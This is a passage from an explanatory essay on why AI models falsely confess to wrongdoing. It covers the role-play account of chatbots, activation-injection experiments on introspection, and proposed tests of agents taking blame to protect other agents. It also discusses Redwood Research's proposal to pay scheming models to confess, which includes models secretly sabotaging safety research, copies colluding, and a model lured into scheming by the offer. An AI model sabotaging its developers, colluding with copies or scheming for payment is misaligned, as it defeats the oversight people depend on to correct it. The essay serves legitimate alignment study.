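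Cooperating after an apology is better evidence for something like guilt than any amount of remorseful language, but there are simpler explanations. A model may have learned the social rule that people who betray others should apologise and make up for it. Its own apology was also in its context when it chose a move, and cooperating is the natural way to continue a text that contains a promise to do better. Ufeoshi and colleagues treat the link between apology and cooperation as an association, because the models chose whether to apologise.

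None of the models in the experiment had betrayed anyone. The researchers made up the previous round and told each model what it had supposedly done, so Gemini and GPT-5.5 apologised almost every time for acts they had not committed. Their apologies matched the story they were given, and the same would happen if somebody falsely told a model that it had deleted a database.

A stronger test would check whether causing one harm makes an agent confess to another. Researchers could let some agents cause an actual loss in a simulated company, one that nobody blames them for and that they cannot repair, while other agents cause none. The researchers would then ask every agent about an unrelated accident. If guilt can move from one act to another, as followers of Freud and Reik would expect, the agents that caused the loss should falsely claim to have caused the accident more often than the others.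 Agents given a chance to repair the loss should do so less often than those given none. An agent that merely has an apologetic style would claim the accident equally often in every condition.

### Protecting someone else

A person who takes the blame for someone else usually knows who the culprit is, as Günther Kaufmann reportedly did. A chatbot that claims to have spied on strangers has no culprit to protect. Protecting someone makes more sense as a motive for agents that work in teams or alongside a user, since they may have a record of who made a mistake.

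Some trained behaviour in language models resembles taking the blame to protect someone else. The remorseful models in Maiya and colleagues' study learned to accept blame that might belong to the user, which could spare the user some embarrassment. But they learned this from a rule the researchers wrote, which applied to every user regardless of how much the user had to lose. In the speeding experiments, by contrast, most people who took the blame said the driver had more to lose.

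Mistral's apologies after being betrayed are another possible case. When it had no information about earlier rounds, it apologised all 30 times the other player betrayed it. Apologising might be a way of taking the blame, but it could not have protected the betrayer, because both players knew what had happened. Both players also defected in the next round all 30 times, so Mistral did not treat the other player kindly afterwards.

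A confession can also benefit someone by accident. The PocketOS agent's confession may have benefited two companies, but nothing suggests that the agent took the blame for their sake.

Neither Maiya and colleagues nor Ufeoshi and colleagues set out to study protection as a motive. A direct test could copy the design of the speeding experiments. An agent would have a reliable log showing who had caused an error, and a manager would ask "What happened?" without accusing anyone. The researchers would vary who was responsible and the consequences.

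| Cause of the error | Consequence if the truth comes out | If the agent protects others | If the agent is just apologetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent | The company will delete that agent | Often takes the blame | Often takes the blame |
| Another agent | None | Rarely takes the blame | Often takes the blame |
| A power cut | None | Rarely takes the blame | Often takes the blame |

Only the difference between the rows would be evidence that the model was protecting the culprit. Researchers could also vary whether the culprit was a copy of the same model, a model from another company or a human user, since people were more willing to take the blame for relatives than for acquaintances.

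### Confusing fantasy with fact

Soon after Bing's chatbot alarmed its first users, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* a way to describe such behaviour without treating the chatbot as a person. On their view, a chatbot plays a character. The developer's hidden instructions describe the character, usually as a friendly and knowledgeable assistant. Each user message then adds to the description and can change it, even unintentionally.

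The model learns its possible characters from the novels, film scripts, interviews and news articles in its training text. One is the computer that turns against people, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films. A user who asks an AI about its dark secrets has written the opening of such a story, and a sinister confession is a likely continuation. This explains the webcam confession better than a wish for attention does, because it accounts for what the chatbot confessed to as well as why it confessed.

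The role-play view also explains why a model can be vague about itself without hiding anything. Shanahan and colleagues use the guessing game Twenty Questions as an example. A user asks the model to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The model does not choose an object at the start, so it has none to hide, but it keeps each answer consistent with the earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers.

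Shanahan and colleagues suggest using repetition to distinguish three kinds of false statement:

- If the model is making something up, its answers will vary widely when it answers the same question many times.
- If it has learned something false or outdated, for example that France are still the football world champions, it will give nearly the same answer each time.
- If it is playing a deceiver, its answers may also be stable, but they should change when it talks to people who know different things.

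Torres could have checked ChatGPT's claim about 12 other people by generating the same reply 20 times. If he had found 7 victims in one version and 40 in another, he could have concluded that the number was invented. This check works less well on questions with few possible answers. If a model always answers "yes" to a question about hidden goals, the answer may be true, or it may just repeat what AI systems usually say in fiction.

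Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models that had not been further trained to behave as assistants, and they were unsure how well their account would apply to models that had. They also say that a chatbot's beliefs and intentions belong only to its characters, since "it is role-play all the way down". This claim is harder to accept for a model that behaves consistently across many situations. They also point out that a model playing a role can do real damage if it controls an email or bank account.

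Role-play also differs from a failure of reality monitoring. When a chatbot without records of its other conversations claims to have manipulated other users, it has no memory of those conversations to misjudge. It is more like Andrew Evans, who concluded that he was guilty without remembering the act.

The comparison is closer within one conversation. A model processes text through many layers of calculation, whose intermediate results are called activations. When the model writes its next words, it can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation as well as on the text. It therefore has something like a record of what it was about to say that does not appear in the transcript.

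Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models use that record. The experiment, first published in 2025, worked as follows:

1. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind.
2. Lindsey filled in the answer for it with an unrelated word, such as "bread".
3. He asked whether the model had meant to say the word or whether it was an accident. The model usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.
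4. He repeated the conversation, but added the pattern of activations that represents bread to the model's activations while it was reading the original sentence.
5. The model now often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it.

The text of the conversation was the same both times, so adding the pattern should have made no difference if the model had only reread the transcript and judged whether "bread" was a likely answer. Lindsey also ruled out two simpler explanations, using 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, so the model was not just confused by the interference. Adding the right pattern after the planted word, when he asked whether the answer was an accident, did not have the same effect either. The model seems to have checked what it had been about to say.

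The models Lindsey tested have some knowledge of their own intentions, and it is usually accurate when nobody interferes. But after Lindsey altered a model's earlier internal activations, it said it had chosen a word that it hadn't, and explained why. In one case the explanation was so strange that the model took it back. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most clearly, and many of the other models showed it to some degree.

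This is the closest any of these studies comes to a failure of reality monitoring. An idea active in the model at the right moment served as evidence that the model had acted on it, much as picturing a murder might make an innocent person more likely to remember committing it. But the experiment involved a single harmless word and directly altered the model's activations, which ordinary users cannot do. It does not show that a model that reads about a crime will come to believe it committed one.

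In another experiment, Lindsey found that models can keep an idea apart from what they are reading. He added the pattern for an unrelated word while a model read a sentence. When he asked what word it was thinking about, the model often named the added word or a related one, and it could still copy the sentence exactly when asked. All the models did much better than chance at getting both right.

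In a third experiment, Lindsey told models that he might be adding a pattern and asked whether they noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the added idea about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never reported one that was not there. Its positive answers were therefore much more informative than its negative ones. If a researcher added a pattern in one trial out of ten, a "no" would lower the chance that a given trial contained one only from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Lindsey says that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

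The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20 percent of trials in which he had added no idea. It said yes in 42 percent of trials in which he had added one, but only 2 of those 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the idea. A vague question that invites a dramatic answer can therefore produce false reports even from a model that answers a precise question reliably.

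Later studies help explain these results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with large open models. These models often detected that something was wrong but could not identify it, and gave common, concrete words such as "apple" instead. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest when a model was in its trained role as an assistant. They conclude that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a model into an assistant, not from its initial training on text.

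Lederman and Mahowald's result resembles the way the coding agents mixed true admissions with doubtful details. The resemblance may be superficial, because an agent can also learn of an accident from the user's complaint or its own list of commands.

A closer test would follow the original research on reality monitoring. An agent would carry out some actions, such as deleting a file, and only plan or write stories about others. Agents that work for a long time often replace the older part of their record with a summary. After this happened, researchers would ask the agent which actions it had really taken and could compare its answers with complete logs. If the agent more often claimed to have made deletions it had only planned or written stories about when it had described them in vivid detail, it would be making the same kind of mistake as people who remember imagined fruit as real.

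### Paying models to confess

Some researchers have proposed paying AI systems to admit that they are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers did not intend. Payment would give a model another reason to accuse itself, closer to the hope of shelter than to any of the four familiar motives.

In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) consider an AI that secretly sabotages its developers' work but is too weak to have a real chance of taking control. It can expect more capable systems, possibly with quite different goals, to replace it soon, so it has little to lose by making a deal. The developers would donate money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop the sabotage and report any security flaws it knew about.

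Redwood Research's proposal describes several ways an innocent AI might accept the offer too. A model that had sabotaged nothing might agree for no particular reason, or a generally well-behaved model might slip into a character who thinks it unjust not to pay AIs. Publicity could make this more likely, because later models would be trained on text about the deals and might come forward with nothing to offer.

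The proposed solution is to pay an AI only if it really is scheming and is able to help. Investigators may not be able to establish this at the time, so most of the money would stay in escrow, a fund neither side controls, until better tools for examining the AI exist. The proposal also leaves open paying a wider range of AIs, for ethical reasons or to show that people keep their promises.

An example with invented numbers shows why the condition matters. Suppose an AI loses 15 units of whatever it values when it makes an admission, perhaps because its developers will retrain it. Suppose also that investigators confirm 80 percent of true admissions and mistakenly confirm 5 percent of false ones.

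| Payment (invented numbers) | Average gain for a scheming AI | Average gain for an innocent AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for any admission | 85 | 85 |
| 100 only if investigators confirm it | 65 | −10 |
| 25 for any admission, plus 100 if investigators confirm it | 90 | 15 |

Payment for any admission rewards true and false confessions equally. If payment depends on confirmation, an innocent AI that confesses loses 10 units on average (5 percent of 100, minus 15), so it should stay silent. The third row resembles a suggestion by a reader of *Making deals with early schemers* on the forum LessWrong that developers pay something for an admission and more for convincing evidence. With these numbers, the payment for an admission is large enough to make lying worthwhile again, and it would have to be below 10 units to avoid this.

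The calculation applies only to an AI that weighs gains against losses. Llama 3.3 70B falsely admitted to having a hidden objective although nobody had offered it anything. Withholding payment would not stop a model that habitually answers yes. Payment could also cause real misconduct, because if only schemers are paid, a model aware of the offer has a reason to start scheming, unless investigators can tell when and why the scheming began.

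Much therefore depends on what an AI can prove. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later post on LessWrong, presents buying evidence of misalignment that people can verify immediately as the most promising kind of trade. For example, developers might ask a retired model to show them where its copies had secretly worked together to sabotage safety research. They could then look for the damage, much as the authorities in Texas could examine the weapon to which Achim Marino led them. An innocent model could still claim to have planted an ordinary bug, so the developers would also need some sign that the damage was deliberate, such as messages between the copies.
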